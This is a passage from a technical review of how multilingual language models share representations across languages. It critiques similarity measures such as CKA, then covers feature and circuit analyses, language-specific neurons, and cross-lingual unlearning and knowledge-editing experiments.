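Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as a default measure, while Holmström and colleagues find it uninformative. Mitra and Kumar tested whether a score changes with length, whereas Holmström and colleagues tested whether it predicts transfer. A measure can pass the first test and fail the second, as a score that was always 1 would.

Mitra and Kumar computed CKA in Mistral-7B separately for each sentence pair, using only tokens that appear in both languages, such as names and punctuation marks, and requiring at least three. The average was 0.9997 for both French and German, with a standard deviation of at most 0.001, so there was little variation for length to explain.

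They interpret the score of 0.9997 as near-complete convergence between the languages. But with ten shared tokens and 4,096 dimensions, random vectors with equal variance would score about 0.998. Shared tokens with very large activations could also push the score towards 1, and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds such activations at start tokens and full stops. The result for code is more informative, since CKA averaged 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and varied widely between problems.

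Mitra and Kumar's code results have a different problem. They report a positive coefficient for length with the RV coefficient, an older statistic, and a negative one with linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the two statistics are the same measure, so Mitra and Kumar must have computed at least one of them in a non-standard way, perhaps by subtracting the means in only one case.

There are therefore strong reasons not to use mean-pooled cosine without a baseline, but only weak reasons to replace it with CKA. Better evidence supports using the cosine gap and the share of correctly matched translations to compare languages within one model, and ILO to compare models. An experimenter who uses CKA should at least report the score for shuffled sentences and the share of variance in the largest components.

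### Unreliable probes and dependent pairs

Rahbar trained a probe in each of 17 languages to tell grammatical from ungrammatical verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B, then tested each probe on the other 16 languages. Probes transferred worse between languages whose grammars differed more (correlation −0.66), which suggests that similar languages share more of their representation of agreement.

But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own languages, so they cannot show whether a representation is shared. These are four of the five languages most unlike the rest of the sample. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Removing them also narrowed the range of differences between languages, which weakens a correlation by itself, so Rahbar could not determine how much of the original pattern came from bad probes.

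Pairs of languages, like pairs of tasks, are not independent observations. Rahbar also tested whether adding one language's grammar direction to the activations for another had less effect the more the two languages differed. Treating the 272 ordered pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006. Shuffling the 17 languages instead gave 0.155, which is no evidence of a trend. The same caution applies to Idris and colleagues' significance tests, which treat up to 132 pairs from 12 languages as independent.

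### Similar representations with different uses

High similarity shows at most that later layers receive similar inputs. Those layers may still process the two languages differently, because their inputs also encode which language the text is in. In Holmström and colleagues' models, a probe on the full activations identified the language at least 96% of the time at every layer.

A small difference between two languages' representations can switch a neuron on or off. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a constant 100, a language marker that is 0 for English and 1 for French, and a content value c between 0 and 1. A sentence and its translation have the same c, so the cosine similarity of their activations is above 0.9999, and CKA between the two languages over many sentences is exactly 1. A later neuron computes max(0, c + marker − 1), which is 0 for English and c for French. If an experimenter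 ablated this neuron, any capability that depends on it would fail in French and be unaffected in English.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that layers with high CKA still each apply a nonlinear transformation to their input, so high similarity between successive layers does not mean that the layers do nothing.

Intervening on representations gives more direct evidence. When Rahbar added a language's own grammar direction to the model's activations for that language, the model's preference for grammatical sentences, measured as a difference in log-probability, rose by 6.21 more than with random directions of the same size. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85 more than random ones. Later layers evidently respond to some of the same grammatical information across languages, but the smaller effect of other languages' directions means that some processing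 may be specific to each language.

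## Features and circuits shared between languages

A score built on features can identify what English and French activations have in common, unlike a high similarity score between the activations. For example, it might show that the model uses a feature for smallness in both languages, and whether that feature influences its answer.

### Features and attribution graphs

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation vector, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so its features stand in for the block's computation. If every layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers may appear as ten separate features, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this repetition by letting a feature contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer:

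predicted MLP output at layer k = D₁ₖz₁ + D₂ₖz₂ + … + Dₖₖzₖ + bₖ

Here zⱼ lists the feature activations at layer j, the matrix Dⱼₖ turns them into a contribution to layer k, and bₖ is a constant.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its connections show how much each feature raises or lowers later features and the score of the answer. The calculation keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers then remove nodes with little influence. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for instance, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the answer.

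### Three sharing scores

Let A be the set of features active on a prompt and G the smaller set that remains in its pruned graph. For a prompt in English and its translation into French, the first two scores are Jaccard indices:

active share = J(A(English), A(French))

attribution share = J(G(English), G(French))

swap success = swaps that give the intended answer / swaps attempted

In a swap, the experimenter finds features that are active on an English prompt, turns them on during a French prompt in place of the features already active there, and checks whether the French answer changes as intended.

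The active share can be high when the attribution share is low. Suppose a model gives the opposite of "small" in English and French. Each prompt activates ten features. Eight are the same in both languages, such as features for quotation marks and for text about words, and together they carry only 10% of the attribution to the answer. The other two are specific to the language and carry 45% each. The two prompts activate 12 distinct features and share eight, so the active share is 8/12, or 0.67. Pruning to 80% of the effect leaves only the two language-specific features in each graph, so the attribution share is 0/4, or 0.

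A swap would also fail in this model. If the experimenter replaced the French pair with the English pair for the opposite of "hot", the new features would promote "cold" instead of "froid".

In other models, a swap could succeed even if both shares were low. A successful swap shows that later layers can use the English feature while processing French, but French text may not normally activate that feature.

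### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The three attribution graphs were similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select a word in that language.

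The researchers grouped features with related meanings, and the groups they considered multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 of those 20 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence there. The cut-off may exaggerate this difference, since a feature just above it in English and just below it in French counts as unshared. Because the researchers had already picked out these features as multilingual, neither count estimates how much of the whole computation the languages share.

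The swaps give stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues replaced one part of the computation at a time:

| Part replaced | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Those that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

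The synonym features worked in all three languages even though they came from an English prompt. But the researchers set them to six times their activation on that prompt, and the answer changed only once they reached about four times. The swap therefore shows that each language has a route from these features to the right kind of answer, but it is weaker evidence of how heavily the model relies on that route at normal activations. The answer changed at about the same strength in each language, which is consistent with a shared mechanism.

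The multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations. Outputs in other languages depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle of the network is multilingual but that English is its default output language.

These are also cases where the method worked. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and circuits that are easy to read may not be typical.

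### Overlap on translated passages

To test whether sharing extends beyond simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on paragraphs about many topics and on their French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated the active share, counting a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the paragraph. As a baseline, they also calculated this share for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

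Features near the beginning and end of the network were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, its proportion of shared features was more than twice that of the smaller model.

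Part of this difference could come from the transcoders, since each model needs its own and feature splitting may lower the overlap more in one model than in the other. The score also doesn't measure how much each feature affects the output, so it cannot show whether the larger model uses more of its shared features to produce answers.

### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and one further model had no English at all. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

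H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ is the fraction of the feature's activating text sequences that are in language 1, and so on for the other languages. The score is 1 for a feature that is equally common in all five languages and 0 for a feature that fires in only one. A feature that is equally common in French and German and absent from the other three languages scores log 2/log 5, or about 0.43.

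In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but a four-layer model did not, so the pattern may require a minimum depth.

The averages weight features by how often they fire. A feature active on half of all tokens counts as much as 500 features that are each active on 0.1%, so a few punctuation features could have a large effect on the curve. The attribution graphs provide some independent support. On prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of multilingual features that contributed to the answer, though circuits for determiners (words like "the") remained largely language-specific.

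Two languages may be more likely to share a circuit when they need the same operation. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined the attention heads that handle subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. The heads were more similar between languages whose verbs visibly change to agree with the subject than in comparisons with languages whose verbs don't.

Swapping languages worked less cleanly in the small models than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Harrasse and colleagues turned off the late features for one language and turned on those for another. This moved the right word in the new language up the model's ranking, but getting it to the top usually took further changes.

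They also report that 77% to 89% of the features specific to one language are specific to another as well. Their stated rule cannot produce these figures. It assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the sequences activating it are in that language, so a feature can belong to two languages only if those sequences are split evenly between them. The percentages must come from some other calculation and cannot be used to estimate sharing.

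### How sharing develops during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed individual neurons through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They collected English sentences for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and translated them into other languages. For each language, they then found the 500 neurons whose activations best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

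Early in training, languages had few of these neurons in common. By the end, two languages shared on average roughly 83 of their top 500 neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.09), while random sets would share two or three. Most of the top neurons still differed between languages.

The overlap between languages was greatest in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also contained many neurons that predicted a concept, but few of these were shared between languages, probably because they responded to particular words.

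Riemenschneider and Frank also intervened on these neurons by setting the top 500 for a concept in Spanish to their typical values for that concept, then letting the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mainly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English.

The later neurons therefore represented the concept but not Spanish. The prompt contained only a start marker, so the experiment does not test whether they would produce Spanish when the context calls for it. With nothing to indicate a language, the model may have defaulted to the one it had seen most.

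### A few shared features that affect many languages

A small overlap in features between languages can be enough for an intervention to carry over from one to another. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for features of informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". For English, Hebrew and Russian, they ranked features by how much more often each one fired on the slang uses than on the literal ones.

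All three languages shared 9 of their top 100 features in one layer and 10 in another, so about 90% of each language's top features were missing from at least one of the other lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels, the three languages shared 0.74 features on average and at most 7.

Yet adding the average direction of the 10 shared features to the activations made the model's output less formal in the three original languages and in all six others tested, including Japanese and Amharic. In those six, the average formality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. About 10% of all the steered texts switched language, mostly to English. Changing these features to adjust the model's tone in English would probably change it in other languages too, even though the active share is low.

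### Names, punctuation and scripts

A passage and its translation often contain the same names, numbers and punctuation marks. A feature that fires on "Berlin" or "1989" raises the share of features active in both, even if the model uses different features for the rest of the text in each language. Comparing against unrelated passages corrects for commas and full stops, which appear in nearly all text, but not for names and dates, which unrelated passages rarely share.

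In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features that six languages shared most consistently on maths problems included some that fire on the full stop or colon just before the answer. These features may help the model start its answer, but they are not evidence of shared arithmetic.

An experimenter can leave out tokens that appear in both versions, or compare two uses of the same word, as Kialy and colleagues did. Their design rules out features that only recognise a slang word, but the two uses can still differ in topic and emotion.

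*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that units associated with a language reflect its writing system more than its grammar. If so, two languages with similar grammar but different alphabets may appear to share less than they do.

### Features that fire on nearly everything

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama-3.2-1B. They kept only features active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the passages in one or more of 15 languages. They then assigned each feature to every language in which it fired at least half as often as in its most frequent language. This gave 540 features specific to one language and 503 shared by two or more. The first filter excludes nearly every feature with a narrow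 meaning, so these counts don't show what fraction of all features is shared.

Features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while language-specific ones were mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers suppressed the features common to all 15 languages by subtracting 40% of each feature's maximum activation at every token. Perplexity rose in every language, by as little as 10% in English and French and as much as 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. Suppressing the features specific to one language mainly harmed the model's performance in that language.

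By Andrylie and colleagues' account, the shared features therefore affect all 15 languages, but unevenly. The result doesn't show that the languages share a particular skill. Adding the same amount instead of subtracting it also raised perplexity in every language, by 12% to 34%, so any large change to such frequently active features may disrupt the model. Suppressing randomly chosen features that are active equally often would show how much of the damage isn't specific to the shared features.

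### Deciding which neurons are language-specific

Whether a neuron counts as language-specific also depends on the definition. Earlier rules count a neuron as active when its activation is above zero, and as language-specific when it is active mainly in one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of each neuron's activations across languages. It splits the languages into two groups whose activations overlap as little as possible and, if the overlap is small enough, assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

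In Llama-3.1-8B, with seven languages, two earlier rules selected 4,587 and 1,814 neurons as specific to a single language, and the new rule selected 2,972. The set of 4,587 shared only 989 neurons with the new rule's set, a Jaccard index of 0.15. The number of language-specific neurons found in a model therefore depends heavily on the rule used to select them.

The earlier rules largely missed the English neurons. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found by the new rule have a negative average activation on English text, so a rule that looks only for positive activations cannot find them. The researchers ablated neurons by setting them to their average over the other languages. Ablating the English neurons found by the earlier rules did no measurable damage, while ablating those found by the new rule raised English perplexity about fourfold. Moving random neurons equally far from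 their usual values had about 1% of the effect, averaged over the seven languages.

About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with another language, usually Japanese. Ablating the few Chinese-only neurons had almost no effect, but ablating 232 neurons common to Chinese and Japanese multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese. If the researchers had left Japanese out of the comparison, many of these shared neurons would probably have counted as specific to Chinese.

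### Computation that the features leave out

The features that an autoencoder or transcoder learns, called its dictionary, depend on its training text. Andrylie and colleagues used a dictionary trained mainly on European languages for Llama, and dictionaries trained mostly on English for Gemma 2. An English-trained dictionary may have many precise features for English but only broad ones for Korean. Korean text would then activate mainly features that also fire on English, which would make the languages look more alike. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this by training their transcoders on equal amounts of each language.

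No dictionary captures everything. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures how much an autoencoder retains by comparing an activation h with its reconstruction ĥ:

fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

At a fidelity of 0.8, the part of the activation that the features miss is a fifth as long as the activation. If that part contains mostly language-specific computation, looking only at the features will overstate how much the languages share. In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, about 75% to 80% of the influence on the answer passed through features, and the rest passed through error nodes that nobody can interpret.

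Attribution graphs also omit changes in attention because they treat attention weights as fixed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the antonym features helped turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens attention heads attended to, so the attribution share leaves out a central part of the circuit. The swaps include this part because they run the original model.

Feature splitting can hide sharing, so Lindsey and colleagues call the generalization they found a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if splitting is the only source of error, because shared names and broad features can push the measured overlap above the true level. Checking how well the dictionary reconstructs activations in each language, and repeating the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes, would show how much these problems affect a given score.

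## Whether unlearning and edits in one language reach the others

An experimenter can test whether two languages share stored knowledge by changing a model in one language and questioning it in the other. Suppose a model knows facts about an author in both English and French, and further training makes it lose them in English. The French answers should fail too if both languages rely on the same stored facts, but survive if each language has its own copy.

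Researchers have run this test with unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, and with model edits, which replace one fact with another. Unlike a similarity score, the test measures what the model can still do. But a change can spread to other languages without shared storage, or fail to spread despite it.

### The transfer table

The results fit in a table with a row for each language of unlearning and a column for each language of questioning. Each cell gives the share of the original score that the model lost:

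transfer = (score before − score after) / score before

Dividing by the starting score matters because a model that could answer few questions in a language has little to lose there.

A model that never learned the facts will still guess some answers, so complete forgetting doesn't necessarily bring the score to zero. If the experimenter has trained such a model for comparison, its score can serve as the floor:

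corrected transfer = (score before − score after) / (score before − never-taught score)

If a score falls from 60 to 30 and the never-taught model scores 20, transfer is 0.5 before correction and 0.75 after it.

The experimenter also needs to test the model in every language on control facts, which it is supposed to keep. If the model's French scores fall by 50% on the target facts and 40% on the control facts, most of the apparent transfer is general damage.

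### Invented authors in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from the experimenters' training.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B about all the authors in one or more languages. They then chose two authors and trained the model, in one language, to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the right answers about them. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Qwen had both learned and unlearned the facts in English, the results were:

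| Language of the question | Score before | Drop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 97% |
| German | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Russian | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Turkish | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Chinese | 14 | 4 | 29% |

Unlearning in English also lowered the model's Russian score by 9 points, which was 60% of the 15 points it could lose. The drop looks small next to the 90-point drop in English because the model had so few points to lose in Russian.

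The percentages for the other languages are imprecise. Two authors have 40 questions between them, so 9 points is fewer than four questions, although the researchers averaged over five choices of authors. For Chinese, the margin of error was larger than the drop. Xiang and colleagues also do not report a never-taught score on this scale. If that score were 5 in Russian, the corrected transfer would be 9/10, or 90%.

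General damage to the model explains little of the Russian result, because the Russian score fell by only 1 point from 12 on the authors that the model was supposed to remember.

### Facts learned in several languages

In this experiment, the model's Russian answers could only have come from its training in English. When the researchers instead taught the facts in English, Chinese and Russian, unlearning them in English lowered the Russian score by only 4 points from 87, or 5%. A high transfer rate for facts learned in one language therefore doesn't mean that facts learned separately in two languages share storage.

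The clearest comparison comes from a model that learned the facts in all five languages, because every starting score was above 90. The table gives transfer in per cent:

| Unlearned in | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 47 | 53 | 20 | 8 |
| German | 41 | 88 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Turkish | 34 | 32 | 95 | 11 | 5 |
| Russian | 14 | 14 | 12 | 88 | 7 |
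| Chinese | 12 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 90 |

How much unlearning transfers between two languages depends on the direction. Unlearning in English removed 53% of the Turkish score, while unlearning in Turkish removed 34% of the English score. Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning spreads furthest from English and Chinese, the languages with the most training text. This table supports that for English but not for Chinese. Unlearning in Chinese removed an average of 14% of the score in the other languages, compared with 25% for German and 20% for Turkish.

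Transfer is highest among English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. The researchers attribute such patterns to shared scripts and language families, but the author names in the questions could also be responsible. A name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is spelled much the same in all three languages, whereas Russian and Chinese normally write it in their own scripts. If the model learned to reply "I'm not sure" whenever that name appeared, it would do the same in any language that shares the spelling, regardless of where it stored the facts. Using the Latin spelling in the Russian and Chinese questions would test this.

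How far unlearning spreads also depends on how many languages are used in training. When the researchers unlearned the facts in English, German and Turkish together, the Chinese score fell by 58% and the Russian score by 65%. Unlearning in only one of those three languages had lowered the Chinese score by 5% to 8% and the Russian score by 11% to 22%. Scores for the remembered authors fell by only about 1 point in both languages, so general damage can't explain the larger drops. Training in a single language may succeed through a change specific to that language, while training in three favours a change that works for all of them and therefore also affects other languages.

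How far unlearning spreads to other languages also depends on the model. In a single run with Gemma2-9B, unlearning facts learned in English removed 85% of the score in both German and Russian.

### Facts that a language can reach but not express

Qwen scored 11 out of 100 on English questions about facts it had learned only in Turkish. Yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44.

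Xiang and colleagues explain this by showing that a question in one language can retrieve a fact that the model can't state in that language. When they asked about the Turkish facts in English but told the model to answer in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. For facts learned in English, its score on German questions rose by 61 points when it could answer in English. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between pairs of languages with larger gains, with a correlation of 0.50.

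The starting score in the transfer formula can therefore greatly understate what the model knows. For the German questions, the score was 11 when the model answered in German and would have been about 72 if the model had answered in English. An experimenter who uses only the lower score can't tell whether unlearning removed the fact or just the model's ability to express it in German.

### Suppressed facts

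Failed transfer is weak evidence that two languages store a fact separately, because unlearning may block the answer later in the network without changing the stored fact. Suppose one unit stores an author's birthplace, and separate units turn it into an English or a French answer. Disabling the English output unit would not affect the French answer, so transfer would be zero even though both languages use the same stored fact.

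Evidence from Xiang and colleagues suggests that something like this happens. Unlearning changed their models' activations mostly in the later layers. The researchers also unlearned a different set of authors and recorded the average change in activations. Subtracting this change from the first unlearned model's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

The subtracted direction contained no information about the forgotten authors, so the facts recovered by subtracting it must still have been in the weights. Subtracting a direction calculated from English questions also restored answers in other languages, which suggests that the suppression, too, is partly shared across languages. The researchers chose the intervention strength that worked best on the forgotten facts, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

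Other experiments suggest that an answer can depend on both shared and language-specific weights. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used UNLEARN, a method that identifies a small set of directions in the weights for the target facts and removes them. Removing only the directions common to all the languages caused forgetting in every language, while removing only those specific to one language caused forgetting mainly in that language.

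If an answer needs both parts, the result of a transfer test depends on which part the unlearning method damages. The same model could show nearly complete transfer with one method and almost none with another.

### Damage that looks like transfer

In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough check for general damage. They matched facts about a target topic with facts of the same type about a neighbouring one, such as Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton. They chose topics more recent than the model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They taught the model both sets of facts in ten languages, then unlearned the target facts in one language at a time.

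They scored answers from 0 to 1 by the overlap of their wording with the right answer. For facts that the model was supposed to forget in every language, the average losses in languages other than the language of unlearning were:

| Method | Target facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 94% | 94% |
| Gradient difference | 81% | 72% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 85% | 49% |
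| SimNPO | 79% | 43% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the right answers less likely and does nothing to protect other knowledge. It appears to transfer best, but the model lost just as much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Gradient difference also trains the model on the neighbouring facts, but this gave them little protection in other languages. NPO weakens the training against an answer as that answer becomes less likely, and SimNPO is a variant of it. With these two methods, forgetting was about 36 percentage points greater on target facts than on neighbouring facts, so some of the transfer was specific to the target.

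Testing the neighbouring facts only in the language of unlearning would have missed most of this damage. NPO lowered the model's score on them in that language by 3%, and SimNPO did not lower it at all, because the training included those facts in the same language. In one experiment with NPO in Arabic, the model scored 0.60 on neighbouring facts in Arabic but an average of only 0.03 in the other nine languages.

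A general test can miss the damage too. In a second experiment, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on a multilingual reading test only from 81% to 79%, but the model lost 80% of its score on neighbouring facts in other languages.

Shao and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, all of which left an average score of 0.16 or less on the target facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. A model that had never learned those facts scored 0.21, so by that standard forgetting was more than complete on average, perhaps because a never-taught model makes plausible guesses while a damaged one may not. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting remains incomplete when it should reach every language, which is true relative to the language of unlearning, where scores were lower still.

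Forgetting was clearly incomplete for some pairs of languages. Gradient difference left a score of 0.52 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.01 in Bengali after unlearning in English.

The second experiment tried to make the model forget facts in one language only, but with every method the forgetting spread to other languages. Even the method that spread least lowered the average score in those languages from 0.81 to 0.18. However, the training included no examples in those languages, so nothing in it trained the model to keep the facts there. The experiment therefore shows that forgetting spreads by default with these methods, but it didn't test whether a method trained to prevent this could succeed.

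### Why the studies disagree

By contrast, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Multilingual Amnesia* that unlearning is largely language-specific. They taught Aya-Expanse-8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. Learning the facts directly in every language probably limited transfer, as it did in Qwen.

But some of their own results show substantial transfer. They measured the average probability per token of the right answer, and divided its value after unlearning by its value before. This ratio was 0.38 in Russian after unlearning in English, and 0.20 in English after unlearning in Russian. Because the ratio is per token, 0.38 makes a ten-token answer about 16,000 times less likely than before (0.38¹⁰).

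Some of this loss is probably damage to the model. Unlearning also lowered the probability of answers the model was supposed to keep, and Farashah and colleagues report that this drop followed the same pattern across languages. In one example, they asked what award an invented author had won. After unlearning in English, the model still answered correctly in French. After unlearning in French, it failed in both languages, but its French answer was a garbled version of the author's name repeated over and over, and its English answer was garbled too.

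Lizzo and Heck found that most unlearning methods fail to spread to other languages, but they used a strict pass-or-fail test. Their follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), explains that a statistical test compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference. They unlearned 400 questions about 20 authors, which is enough for the test to detect fairly small differences, so a method could remove most of the knowledge and still fail.

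In the three multilingual models studied most closely, every method except UNLEARN failed even when both the unlearning and the testing were in English. These methods' failure in Spanish is therefore not evidence that the models store facts separately for each language.

The effect of unlearning in English with UNLEARN spread to other languages. Llama 3 passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet (p-values of 0.17 to 0.25), but failed in Hindi written in its usual script (p-value of 0.04). The facts and the language were the same in both versions of Hindi, so the difference comes from the script.

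Unlearning also did some general damage here. Llama 3's score for other abilities fell from 0.59 to 0.51 in Spanish and from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi script, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 in English. The follow-up paper argues that testing in one language can't show that private information is gone. That argument is sound, but the paper uses the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence on how far unlearning spreads.

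The studies therefore disagree partly because they used different measures. A fall in probability, a wrong answer and a failed statistical test can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The studies also used different models, methods and ways of teaching the facts.

### A shared habit of answering

Unlearning can also spread because the model learns a new way of answering. Farashah and colleagues tried to remove national stereotypes from a model by training it on multiple-choice questions, such as where a wealthy person is from. The training discouraged the stereotyped answer and encouraged "Unknown". After training in English, the model chose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages tested.

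This could mean that the languages share their stereotypes, or only that the model learned to prefer "Unknown". The researchers found that when training didn't penalize the model for changing its other answers, it gave neutral replies even to unrelated questions. A habit like this can spread between languages while the stereotypes remain, and refusals learned in safety training might spread this way too. Testing the model in every language on questions for which "Unknown" is plainly wrong would help separate the two explanations.

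The training that Xiang and colleagues used also rewards a general reply such as "I'm not sure". However, their model kept answering questions about the other authors, so if it learned to give such a reply, it must have done so only for questions about the forgotten authors.

### Edits from English to other languages

An edit should raise the score for the new answer, so the formula changes:

edit transfer = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

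The score before the edit matters because most studies give partial credit for answers that share words or tokens with the new one. A model can therefore score well above zero without having learned the edit.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, edited facts in Llama2-Chat-7B in English and tested the model in eleven other languages. One of their methods, MEMIT, calculates changes to the weights of selected MLP blocks. They don't report scores for the unedited model, but another method, FT-L, gives a rough idea of them, because it often failed to make the edit even in English. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

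| Tested in | MEMIT | FT-L |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 53 |
| German | 65 | 40 |
| French | 62 | 40 |
| Russian | 45 | 40 |
| Chinese | 52 | 52 |
| Thai | 36 | 36 |

MEMIT and FT-L both scored 52 in Chinese, so there may have been no transfer, although MEMIT's score alone might suggest that about half of each edit carried over. In German, using the FT-L score as the baseline gives a transfer of 25/60, or about 42%. These estimates are approximate because FT-L changed the model too.

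The edits carried over to German and French much more than to Russian, Chinese and Thai. One explanation is that languages with the same script share more of their stored facts. Another is that many of the new answers were names spelled the same way in English, German and French, so a model that had learned only to produce the same string would be marked correct in all three. Scoring names separately from words that need translation would help distinguish these explanations.

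Wu and colleagues also introduce a method called X-KDE, which raised the score in Chinese to about 93. It trains the model to apply an edit supplied alongside the question, even if they are in different languages. Because the edit stays outside the weights, this result shows that the model can use English information to answer in Chinese, but it does not show whether the two languages share stored facts.

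### Chinese and English edits

Most multilingual tests of editing translate English questions, which may favour facts that are better known in English. For *CLM-Bench* (2026), Hu, Zhou and Xiao wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese, many about Chinese history and literature, and then produced English versions. One of the false facts is that medieval Europe's main form of economy was industrial manufacturing.

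The researchers made 1,000 edits at once in Llama3-8B with MEMIT. The unedited scores are missing here as well. Another method, PMET, barely changed the model's answers, and its scores suggest a starting level of about 43% in Chinese and 19.5% in English:

| Edited in | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Estimated starting score | 43% | 19.5% |

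Edits in either language had almost no effect in the other. With these starting scores, transfer was about 1.4/57, or 2%, from English to Chinese and close to zero from Chinese to English. Within the edited language, the values were much higher, at about 70% for English and 35% for Chinese.

Hu and colleagues explain this by comparing how the edits changed the weights. The cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was 0.03 to 0.04, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Editing in both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. They conclude that current models store knowledge in Chinese and English in separate subspaces.

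Their comparison of neurons gives a different impression. They selected the neurons that the edits changed most in each language. With 1,000 edits, the Jaccard index between the two sets reached almost 0.32, which means that nearly half the neurons in each set were also in the other if the sets were the same size. That is far more than expected by chance if each set contained the top 5% of neurons, as in another of their comparisons.

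The Chinese and English edits also had different targets, since each makes the model produce words in its own language. The changes might therefore point in different directions even if the model used the same neurons to recall the original fact. It is also unsurprising that the changes add up, because MEMIT calculates them by solving a linear problem.

More generally, an edit inserts a new answer at a location determined by the editing method. The model may have stored the original fact elsewhere, so the direction of the inserted change is weak evidence about whether Chinese and English shared that fact before the edit.

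## Whether safety training in one language reaches the others

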